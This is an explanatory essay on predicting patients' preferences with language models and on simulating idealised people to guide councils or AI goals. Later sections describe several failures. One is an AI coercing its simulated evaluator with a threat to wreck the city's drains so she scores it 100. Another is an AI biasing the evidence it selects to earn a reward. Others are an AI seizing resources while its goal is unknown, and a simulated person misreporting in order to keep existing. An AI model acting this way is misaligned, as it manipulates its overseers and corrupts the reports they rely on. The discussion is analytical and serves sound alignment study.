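Nobody has yet tested a complete P4. The closest test is a pilot by Starke and colleagues, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which applied machine learning to survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland but did not use a language model trained on each person's own writing. According to Earp and colleagues, its average accuracy was up to 70.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and its developers considered this as good as or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy.

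That is promising, but the program and the surrogates predicted different people's answers to different questions, and one set may have been easier. An accuracy of 70.6 per cent would also mean little if 70 per cent of people gave the same answer, because a program could score 70 per cent by always predicting that answer. A fairer test would compare how well the program, the patients' relatives and a rule that always picks the most common answer predict the same patients' answers to the same questions.

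Other early tests are harder to interpret. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 had to predict how 605 synthetic people would choose between two donor kidneys, after seeing up to five of each person's other choices. Researchers had generated all these choices from a statistical model of real patients' answers, so the test could show only how well GPT-4 recovers the patterns in that model. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), a conference abstract, concludes that language models can do better than typical caregivers, but it puts caregivers' accuracy at 50 per cent, which is much easier to beat than two-thirds.

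Earp and colleagues also cite Park's simulations as a sign of what an interview-based P4 might achieve. They say that an accuracy of about 85 per cent would be much better than most surrogates', but Park's 85 per cent was normalised accuracy, not raw agreement.

### Testing forecasts against other forecasts

Both predictors depend on what people say they would want in situations they haven't experienced. If developers train a program on some of these forecasts and test it on others, it can score perfectly while repeating people's mistakes. Suppose 70 out of 100 people say they would refuse a ventilator, but only 40 do when they need one. A program that reproduced all 100 forecasts would score 100 per cent in the test and be wrong about at least 30 people.

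Serene Ong and colleagues proposed the digital life model in 2025 to try to break this circle. As Wilkinson and colleagues describe it, developers would start with a model of a person's present values, personality and relationships, then run it through many possible futures to see how the simulated person's outlook changed. They would also give the model evidence about how similar people had expected to react in comparable situations and how they had actually reacted.

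In the ventilator example, the records show that at least 30 of the 70 people who expected to refuse changed their minds. If nobody changed in the other direction, 40 of the 70 refused. For someone like Maria's father, who had always said he would refuse, the model could therefore start with a 57 per cent probability of refusal (40 ÷ 70) instead of assuming he would refuse. It could then adjust this using other information about him, such as how he had coped with losing his sight in one eye.

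Like statistical calibration, this corrects only an average, and someone has to decide which people are similar to Maria's father. The figure may be 57 per cent if they choose other retired bus drivers, but 35 per cent if they choose other men who have already lived with a disability.

A digital life model is also more ambitious than a P4, which estimates what a patient would choose now from their earlier values. The digital life model simulates how those values might change. Ong and colleagues intend it mainly for adults who can still decide for themselves and want to know how they might later feel about a decision. This makes it more like the council's simulation of Maria, but it simulates changes that life might bring about, whether or not they improve the person's judgement.

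Supporters suggest first testing the model where less is at stake, for example by predicting how people will react to exam results, job applications or minor health news. Researchers can then ask the same people how they reacted. Wilkinson and colleagues say that success would be some evidence that the method works, but would not prove that it is accurate elsewhere.

Such tests could expose a bad model. If it predicts that a student who fails an exam will be miserable for a year, and she is cheerful again within months, it shouldn't be trusted on life support. Passing is harder to interpret. A model may learn from exams and job applications that people recover from disappointment faster than they expect, and so predict that Maria's father would soon get used to being paralysed. He might, but failing an exam doesn't damage the brain or leave somebody dependent on others for every meal. Like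 Wedgwood's clay thermometer, the model would have to make predictions far outside the range in which anyone had checked it.

Earp and colleagues suggest a test that is closer to the real decision. Researchers could use earlier data to predict what patients who are known to be about to lose capacity will want, ask them shortly before they lose it, and ask again after recovery where possible. This replaces a healthy person's guess with the opinion of someone who is already ill. However, only patients who recover can answer the second time, and by then they have lived through whatever the doctors decided.

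Since the patient cannot confirm any method's prediction, Earp and colleagues want researchers to compare methods with each other. Researchers would give competent people the same scenarios and see whether a relative, a population-based predictor or a P4 comes closest to their answers. This is the right way to choose between imperfect methods if the scenarios favour none of them. But a P4 trained on a patient's earlier questionnaires has an advantage when the test is another questionnaire. A daughter who expects her father to change his mind at the last moment would score worse than the P4 even if she were right.

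### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Beatrice Marchegiani argues that a P4 fails even at its own task. It is supposed to be accurate and to base its answer on evidence about the individual patient, because otherwise it is no better than a population-based predictor in this respect. Her argument turns on whether the patient's digital records contain such evidence:

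1. If they do, doctors and relatives can read it themselves, so the P4 is unnecessary.
2. If they don't, the P4 has to fill the gap with patterns from its general training, so it is unhelpful.

In the first case, she thinks the P4 is also worse than the original evidence. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. A month earlier, in a long, serious exchange of messages, Alice told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than this. The P4 correctly predicts that Alice wouldn't want life support. But the family would learn more from the messages, because they show when she said it, to whom, and whether she was joking, and fine-tuning generally loses such details.

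In the second case, the P4 can mislead. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, it may still predict that she wants life support, and nobody can tell from its answer that this is a guess. If it also imitates her style, the answer may sound like her to her family even though it isn't based on her opinions.

Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Suppose Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and repeated its teaching in hundreds of messages. Recently she told one friend that she had begun to doubt the teaching, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgement. A model fine-tuned on her messages tends to reproduce the view she expressed more often. Developers could train it longer on the most important messages, as Earp and colleagues suggest, but Marchegiani replies that anyone who knows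 which messages are important can just read them instead.

She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. A clinician would ask whether the patient would want to stay alive in a given condition, and the program would search the patient's records for relevant statements. It would quote them word for word, grouped into for and against, with dates, sources and links. The family and the doctors would then weigh them. If the program found nothing, it would be less likely to invent a confident answer. The drawback is a loss of privacy, since a search for Alice's opinion of life support might also show her parents that she was having an affair, or expose what a friend had told her in confidence. Marchegiani accepts that this problem is worse than with a P4 and suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

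The argument is convincing for a case like Alice's messages to her friend, but evidence about a person doesn't have to be something they said that can be quoted. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, each of 50 synthetic cancer patients answers 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differ in survival, health limitations and cost, and GPT-4 uses 28 of the answers to predict the other 20. No single one of the 28 answers a new question, though together they may settle it. Suppose Maria's father had consistently been willing to give up two months of life to avoid one month in hospital. He would refuse a treatment that added eight months to his life but kept him in hospital for five, because avoiding those five months would be worth ten months of life to him. A retriever could show his family all 28 answers, but someone would have to calculate what they implied.

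The retriever also relies on general assumptions more than it seems to. In Marchegiani's sample output, the statements against life support include Alice's registration as an organ donor, and those in favour include an email in which she told a new colleague that faith was a big part of who she was. Neither mentions life support, so the program has to sort them by assuming what donors and religious people usually want, which is the kind of reasoning Marchegiani criticises in the P4. The family can, however, see the email and choose to ignore it.

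Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it isn't a reply to her, but it addresses some of the same issues. They treat a model's tendency to fall back on its general training as a technical problem, since developers can change how strongly fine-tuning affects the model. They also say that a P4 could give reasons, for example that John once wrote to Jack that he would never want to live in the state Jack's father was in after a stroke. Above all, they want to compare the P4 with present practice, where some patients have no relatives and others have relatives who haven't seen them for months.

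The example of John's email supports Marchegiani as much as it supports the P4, because a retriever could also have found the email. A language model can also give a reason that played no part in its answer, or cite an email that doesn't exist. A P4 that linked every reason to a real document would avoid citing invented emails, but it would then be partly a retriever. Earp and colleagues have a better case for patients without relatives or relevant records, since a population-based guess may be all there is, and doctors can use it honestly if they know it is a guess.

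The surest remedy is to ask people while they can still answer. Several writers suggest that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve, so that the patient can check the prediction. Funer and Hempeler, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, add that a directive is an act of will, like signing a contract, as well as evidence of what someone would choose. If Maria's father approves a directive and doctors follow it, they are carrying out his decision, even if he might have decided differently on the day.

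### Children and the preferences that a decision creates

A young child has never had the capacity to make such a decision. Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether a predictor could instead estimate what the child will want as an adult. Their main example is Hannah, a 12-year-old who had leukaemia at four and whose treatment damaged her heart. Her doctors recommend a transplant and think she will probably die within months without one. She refuses, wants to go home, and says she won't change her mind.

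The case is based on that of a real girl, Hannah Jones, whose refusal was widely publicised in Britain in 2008. She changed her mind and had the transplant. At 18 she said she was glad, and that she wouldn't be alive otherwise. A retriever that searched her messages in 2008 would presumably have found a clear and accurate record of her preference, even though she was about to change her mind.

Substituted judgement for an adult like Maria's father relies on the person he was before the stroke, and most people accept that this person had a right to decide about his own future. For a child, it has to rely on a future adult who doesn't exist yet and may never exist. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that such a person can have the authority to decide for the child, so they treat predicted preferences as evidence about the child's best interests, to weigh alongside other evidence.

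They also separate two questions that are easy to confuse: what the adult Hannah would choose if she could travel back and make the decision herself, and whether she will be glad of the decision others made. Follow-up interviews mostly give evidence on the second. A woman may be glad that her parents refused an operation, because she likes the life she has had, and still think she would have chosen the operation herself.

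The decision may also change the person who later judges it. Wilkinson and colleagues call a preference self-reinforcing if people tend to end up favouring whichever option they had, and self-negating if they tend to end up wishing for the other one. These invented figures show what each would look like:

| Type of preference | Would favour treatment later, if treated | Would favour treatment later, if not treated |
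|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing | 90% | 20% |
| Self-negating | 30% | 80% |

In the first row, most people approve of what happened to them whether or not they had the treatment. In the second, most regret it either way. A program could predict all four figures correctly and still give the parents little help. Maria's father was at least supposed to have one answer, though nobody could observe it. Here there are two possible adults, one for each decision, and their answers may differ.

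Follow-up studies can't easily show that this is happening. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a disputed claim that adolescents with gender dysphoria who take puberty blockers are more likely to go on to take cross-sex hormones than those who don't. If the claim is true, starting the treatment may have influenced how they came to see themselves, or doctors may have correctly picked out those whose identity would last. The figures would be the same either way, and Wilkinson and colleagues don't favour either explanation.

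How a decision is made can also affect how the patient later feels about it. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that Hannah may have felt free to change her mind because the adults had accepted her refusal. If they had forced the transplant on her, she might have resented it for life. Even telling her that a program had predicted she would give in could have strengthened or weakened her resolve to refuse.

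Death removes some of the evidence. Suppose 100 children refuse a treatment, 60 of them die before they grow up, and 30 of the 40 survivors say they are glad they refused. Researchers would find that 75 per cent of the adults they could interview approved of the refusal, and a program trained on those interviews would learn only from people lucky enough to survive.

Some of these difficulties are matters of time and data. Researchers have to wait six years to check a prediction about a 12-year-old's opinion at 18, and 28 years to check one about her opinion at 40. Children who will never gain the capacity to decide are a harder case, because no amount of waiting would produce an answer to compare with the prediction. Wilkinson and colleagues think predictors are probably inappropriate for these children, and most promising for adolescents who will soon be able to decide for themselves and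 can already answer detailed questions about what matters to them.

Even for these adolescents, someone has to choose which later self's opinion counts. Hannah might be grateful for a transplant at 18, tired of its side effects at 35 and grateful again at 60. If a program predicted all three opinions correctly, her parents would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

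## Whether a correct simulation would deserve to be relied on

Even if the program is right, the council still has to decide what to do, just as Hannah's parents would have if a program had correctly predicted every opinion she would hold as an adult. Suppose the real Maria would have answered 40 million after her year of study, as the program predicted. The year might still have made her a worse judge, or put her in circumstances that distorted her answer. Both risks grow if the council asks for a thousand years of reflection instead of one.

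### Thinking that changes the thinker

Some people defend simulated reflection on the grounds that making AI safe will take a lot of thinking anyway, so simulated people may as well do it. Stuart Armstrong replied that thinking that solves a set problem differs from thinking that changes the thinker's own values. He considers it fairly safe to have ten copies of himself spend a week each on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample. But he thinks that telling an AI to do whatever a copy of him would have done after thinking about morality for ten thousand years would invite value drift.

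Many questions fall between these extremes. Without a theory of human values to sort them, Armstrong suggests using common sense about how long the thinking lasts, what kind of problem it is and how much information the simulation outputs. Maria's year is short and the council wants only a figure, but the question is largely about values. If she developed a passion for concrete during the year, it would not make a mathematical proof of hers any less valid, but it would lead the city to spend more on the flood barrier.

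The council can't simply forbid the simulated Maria to change her values, because it wanted to know whether study would change them. One of Armstrong's readers made a similar exception for questions about the nature of morality, where he would probably want some drift. Another was more worried that values would become fixed on the wrong ones, as happens with people who form their opinions when young and defend them for life. If the simulated Maria gives the same figure in year 900 as in year 3, it may be because she has found her answer or because she has stopped considering other views.

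### Ten years in a locked house

Armstrong thinks everyone would spot the flaws in a plan to make AI safe by locking researchers in a house without internet for ten years and seeing what they came up with. Researchers today work in different institutions and try different approaches. Colleagues and outsiders correct them, and ordinary life keeps their moral views in touch with other people's. They would lose all this in the house. Yet if the plan uses a simulation instead of a house, people think about it more abstractly and are more willing to accept it.

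He expects a simulation to be more alienating than the house, partly because its inhabitants would know that someone could adjust their moods and tiredness. He thinks such a project could work, but only if a lot of psychologists and some anthropologists help plan it carefully.

Wei Dai suggested that the simulated people could spend their first few years working out how to guard against drift. Armstrong expected to fail at this on his own inside the simulation, though he thought a group might succeed. Dai agreed that the group was important, because a person who thought alone for even a few years would probably go mad. But someone outside the simulation has to choose the group's first members and decide how they interact, how they settle disagreements, and when they may change the rules. A badly designed group could turn nasty before it improved itself.

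Another participant proposed a virtual copy of a pleasant town, with food in the shops and at least 30 inhabitants, preferably a few hundred, including the researchers' friends and families. The researchers would work there for a few years. The participant thought that any run much longer than a human lifetime would be dangerous.

Dai also questioned what the simulation should be compared with. He expected the real world to soon become strange enough to cause drift too, in which case a well-designed virtual environment might be the safer place to think. In the discussion under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, one participant notes that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings and their contests for status. Some of these contests may make people want to fix their views and rule out further reflection. The actual Maria may therefore drift,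 or get stuck, whether or not anyone simulates her.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that real people's values are safe, but it supports short simulations much better than long ones. Suppose the real world has a 5 per cent chance each year of corrupting Maria's values, and the virtual town has only a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, her values have a 60 per cent chance of being intact in the real world (0.95¹⁰) and a 90 per cent chance in the town (0.99¹⁰). But a fast computer could run a thousand simulated years during those ten real ones. After about 51 simulated years the town has lost its advantage, and after 1,000 her values have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being intact. Dai could answer that the risk needn't stay at 1 per cent, because the inhabitants would be working to reduce it. The safety of a long run would then depend on how quickly they succeeded.

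One of Armstrong's readers suggested that engineers look for problems by running many copies with slightly different starting conditions, for periods from a week to ten thousand years. They would measure how closely the verdicts agreed before reading any of them. If the simulated Marias agreed after a week, a year and a century but scattered after a millennium, the council might reasonably stop at the century. Measuring agreement first would also keep the councillors from choosing the run length that gave the figure they liked. However, the check would miss any drift that all the copies shared, because their verdicts would still agree.

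### Judging from a distance

People who discussed Dai's proposal objected, among other things, to relying on someone who lives in a safe virtual environment to judge situations they have never been in. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people, but then he accepted an offer to be waterboarded and quickly changed his mind. He evidently learned something from the experience, though it is hard to say exactly what, since he must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant.

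Idealised people could choose such experiences when they felt ready, whereas real people have to deal with new situations as they arise. The participant who had raised the objection accepted this, but still doubted that an idealised person would volunteer for waterboarding, even if the experience mattered for deciding what should happen to real people. Similarly, the simulated Maria could ask to experience a flood, but she might well decide that reading about one was enough.

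An environment can be too comfortable or not comfortable enough. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal, describes a kidnapped man who has to spend the rest of his life in a box answering an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone of cancer. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Removing the parts of his brain that produce resentment or boredom isn't an option, because they may do other things too. If the simulation stops as soon as he answers, he may think mostly about his own death.

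Christiano's proposal gives the person unlimited computing power, so the reply was that they would probably start by creating pleasant surroundings and some company. But they might create an attractive companion and put off the question for ever. Their early choices about their surroundings could also affect all their later choices. The council could avoid some of these problems by designing a comfortable town itself and setting a deadline, but its design would then influence the verdict.

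### A person who knows she is simulated

The simulated Maria may also realise that she is a simulation. *Formalizing value extrapolation* promises pleasant surroundings but concedes that someone surrounded by apparently infinitely powerful computers would realise that their situation was hypothetical. This would probably change their views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. The simulated Maria might decide, for instance, that simulated people have strong claims on the city's budget.

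The simulated Maria might also lose interest in the future. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas quotes an argument by Jenkins that we are very probably living in a simulation, which is likely to end at the point in history when such simulations become widely available. On this view, planning beyond that date would be futile. If she accepted a similar argument, she might spend nothing to prepare for a flood in 200 years, although the real city would still flood.

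Thomas calls this reasoning highly speculative, and argues that discovering lots of simulations needn't increase the odds that you are in one. That might reassure someone whose only evidence was the number of simulations. But the simulated Maria may have other evidence, such as remembering the long interview the engineers used to build her, and noticing that her neighbours never need a plumber.

The council could try to hide the truth from her. A later version of Christiano's proposal relies on predictions about people who live in the real world under an AI's protection. Ideally, nobody in the process could tell that they were only part of a prediction. Dai asked how anyone would get such people to say what the actual person should do now, since they would be busy with their own lives. If someone copied one of them and explained the problem to the copy, it would know it was not in the real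 world. Christiano answered that the people should evaluate only their own future, so nobody would have to tell them about another world.

Hiding the truth works better for this version than for the council's, because the council's simulation of Maria is supposed to be better informed than she is. A simulated Maria who is wrong about whether her street exists is badly informed about something important. If she knows the truth, the council can instead ask her to answer as though she were in the real city. Real people can do this to some extent, as when a judge ignores inadmissible evidence.

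### Whose interests she serves

Dai pointed out that if selfishness is among the values a person would keep after reflection, the idealised person may look after themselves instead of the actual person. A faithful simulation of Maria would care about herself as much as the real Maria does, so she may want the council to keep paying for the electricity that runs her, when the real Maria wants a dry house. If the simulation ends when the simulated Maria gives her figure, she has a reason to ask for another year of study.

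A similar problem affects Christiano's later version, in which predicted people report whether their future turned out well and the AI uses their reports to choose what to do now. Suppose one of them realises that the AI made a serious mistake early on. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different course and she will never exist, so she may claim to be satisfied. Christiano had no clear solution, though he thought many other ways of defining values faced worse forms of the problem.

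The council could reduce the temptation by promising to keep the simulated Maria running in comfort whatever she says, and by asking her only questions in which she has no stake. The promise helps only if she believes it, and the engineers who built her could have made her believe it whether or not it was true. Still, actual people have conflicts of interest too. The real Maria owns a house on a flood plain, and her simulation may be more impartial about the barrier because it no longer lives there.

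### When an AI can influence the person who sets its goal

In proposals like Christiano's, the simulated person's verdict becomes an AI's goal. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* worried that the AI might influence the simulated person towards an easy goal, since some goals would be much easier to achieve than others. The AI might be able to do this without sending her a message, because if she is trying to predict how it will behave, its behaviour affects her decision through her prediction.

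Suppose the simulated Maria has to score the AI's work from 0 to 100, and the AI's goal is to get a high score. She works out that the AI will wreck the city's drains unless she gives it 100, so she does. The AI never contacted her, but it gained by being the sort of system that would carry out the threat. The participant who raised this worry at first thought it was a strong argument against the whole approach.

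Another participant replied that the AI has no such control if the person doesn't listen to it. The person should be in a sealed box with the AI outside, the reverse of the arrangement researchers often discuss for containing a dangerous AI. She should receive no input, avoid running a copy of the AI and hand over her result without looking at what the AI does with it. The objector accepted that the danger then fell under a general rule that simulated people shouldn't run unsafe AIs.

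The seal has a drawback, because someone who can't examine the AI can't correct its behaviour. Christiano wanted the simulated people to be free to simulate the AI and watch it reasoning about them before deciding its score. They might also break the seal once they thought they understood enough to do so safely. If they were wrong, the AI could influence them.

The council faces a simpler version of this problem. Suppose one AI selects the flood studies for Maria's simulated year, and the council later rewards the same AI for delivering whatever she recommends. The AI could select studies that favour a cheap, easy barrier, and a correct simulation would reproduce her response to that biased selection. The council should therefore have somebody else choose the studies.

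### Results that people can check for themselves

A valid proof would still be valid despite these problems. If one of Armstrong's copies went mad and then proved a theorem, mathematicians could check the proof line by line and accept it. People could also check some of what the simulated Maria might produce. If she says that the city's flood map leaves out an old drainage tunnel, the council can send someone to look. If she finds an arithmetic mistake in an engineer's report, anyone can redo the calculation.

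Arguments are harder to check, because people can accept bad ones, or accept a good one and be misled about how much it settles. Suppose there are ten good reasons to build the barrier and ten to repair the school first, and the simulated Maria presents eight of the first ten and two of the others. The council could check all ten reasons she gives, find nothing wrong with them and still get a false impression of the balance, because it has to trust her to have chosen them fairly.

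Without supporting reasons, the figure of 40 million is only testimony, so its value as evidence depends entirely on how likely its source is to be right.

### How much testimony should change Maria's mind

*Whose expected value?*, a post on how people should estimate the value of their actions, proposes a principle called Ideal Reflection, under which your beliefs should match what you expect an ideal version of yourself to believe. Suppose Maria is considering whether the city should build the barrier before it repairs the school roof. She thinks an ideal Maria is equally likely to be 90 per cent or 30 per cent confident that it should. Her own confidence should then be the average, 60 per cent.

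The program now simulates idealised Maria and says yes. Let r be the probability that the program gives the right answer, and assume it is the same whether the right answer is yes or no. By Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a probability when they get new evidence, her confidence should become

0.6 × r / (0.6 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r))

The results are very different for different values of r:

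| How often the program is right | Maria's confidence if it says yes | Maria's confidence if it says no |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 39% | 78% |

If the program is right 50 per cent of the time, it is no better than a coin toss and its user should ignore it. If it is right only 30 per cent of the time, it is wrong more often than it is right, so its agreement should make the user less confident.

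Without validation, nobody knows which row applies, though Maria could guess. If she thinks the program is equally likely to be right 90 per cent or 30 per cent of the time, she can treat a single answer as 60 per cent likely to be right, and a yes would raise her confidence to 69 per cent. But that figure is no better supported than her guess about the program.

The formula can also mislead Maria if the program detects which way she leans and repeats her opinion. If she is right 60 per cent of the time when she is 60 per cent confident, the program will be right 60 per cent of the time too, and the formula would again give 69 per cent. She would have counted her opinion twice. Her confidence should stay at 60 per cent, because the program would have answered yes whether or not the claim was true. To avoid this, she has to know how often the program answers yes when she leans towards yes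 but the right answer is no.

A correct simulation removes only part of the uncertainty. Suppose idealised Maria would be right 90 per cent of the time, and the program matches her 70 per cent of the time, with the two kinds of error independent. The program gives the right answer when both are right or when their errors cancel out:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

If the program's answer is yes, Maria's confidence should rise to 74 per cent. If the program matched idealised Maria perfectly, it would be right 90 per cent of the time, because it would make all the mistakes she would. On the view that idealised Maria's verdict is right by definition, she would make no mistakes, and the program's reliability would depend only on how well it matched her.

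Even an accurate program may not affect what Maria does. If she supports the barrier whenever her confidence is above 50 per cent, a yes from a program that is right at least half the time won't change her decision. A no should change it only if the program is right more than 60 per cent of the time. A council that would build the barrier whatever the result would waste money on a simulation.

### A source of arguments

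The council could ignore the verdict and use the simulation only to look for arguments, facts and mistakes. It would then need to trust the simulation very little, because people would judge the findings on their merits, as they would with a program that retrieves a patient's own words. Even a simulation with values unlike Maria's could help by finding a consideration that everyone else had missed.

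But people can judge only arguments they can follow, and the council commissioned the simulation because Maria didn't have a year to spare. If the decisive argument takes six months to understand, it won't help her this week. The council would also still depend on the simulation to choose a fair set of arguments. It could use a separate simulation to argue the other side, which would help if both sides had arguments she could understand.

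### An adviser

An adviser's verdict deserves some weight even when nobody can check the reasons for it. The argument is that most people would change their minds if they learned that a wiser version of themselves disagreed, and it would be odd to give that version no weight merely because its reasons were long. Ignoring the verdict is also risky because, as one of Armstrong's readers put it, the alternative to acting on what you would decide after more thought is acting on less thought.

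Joe Carlsmith is strongly inclined to defer to a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see what his actions really do to other people, but is not much cleverer than he is. He then imagines the ghost making copies of itself, altering its own mind and building a civilisation. As the ghosts become harder to understand, he becomes less confident in their values. This approach would give more weight to a Maria who had studied for a year than to one who had reflected for a thousand.

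An adviser's weight should depend on its reliability, which the council doesn't know. Familiarity is a poor guide to reliability, since a simulation could keep Maria's sense of humour and lose her concern for her neighbours. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to an idealised self. Someone with no settled view on how to weigh future people has little to lose, but someone who is sure that the poorest streets should come first could give up something she is willing to fight for to follow the result of a partly arbitrary procedure.

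### A final authority

If the simulation were the final authority, no actual person could overrule it. People who favour this worry more about the actual person than about the simulation. In Dai's proposal, an AI follows a group of idealised people because the real ones may become corrupt or fall under someone's control. If the real people could overrule the idealised group, so could anyone who had corrupted or gained control of them. *AGI and Lock-in*, a study of how long institutions could last with the help of advanced AI, points out that brain emulation could preserve entire minds, which people could consult about future choices. A city that wanted to keep a promise to its flood victims for 200 years could consult the preserved minds of the people who made it, instead of relying on politicians to interpret an old document.

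The main objection to making a verdict binding is that errors would last. Suppose a verdict has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the council treats it as advice and corrects any mistake after ten years, the expected time under a wrong policy is one year. If the verdict binds the city for 200 years, the expected time is 20 years, though the simulation is equally accurate.

An AI that takes its goal from the verdict may also have to act before it knows what the verdict will be. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* feared that such an AI would have no human values to guide it until then, and might destroy much of the world while gathering resources. Another replied that an AI clever enough to see that taking control of the world would serve its goal could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That seems likely if the AI can already predict roughly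 what the simulated person will want. Otherwise it may not know what to protect, and might even use up everything people value to build computers for working out the verdict.

One of Armstrong's readers suggested an alternative that keeps actual people in charge, in which humanity does the ten thousand years of thinking itself and each generation passes the task to the next. People would have to prevent catastrophes for all that time, and their values could drift as easily as a simulated person's. But each generation would live with the results of the last one's decisions and could change them.
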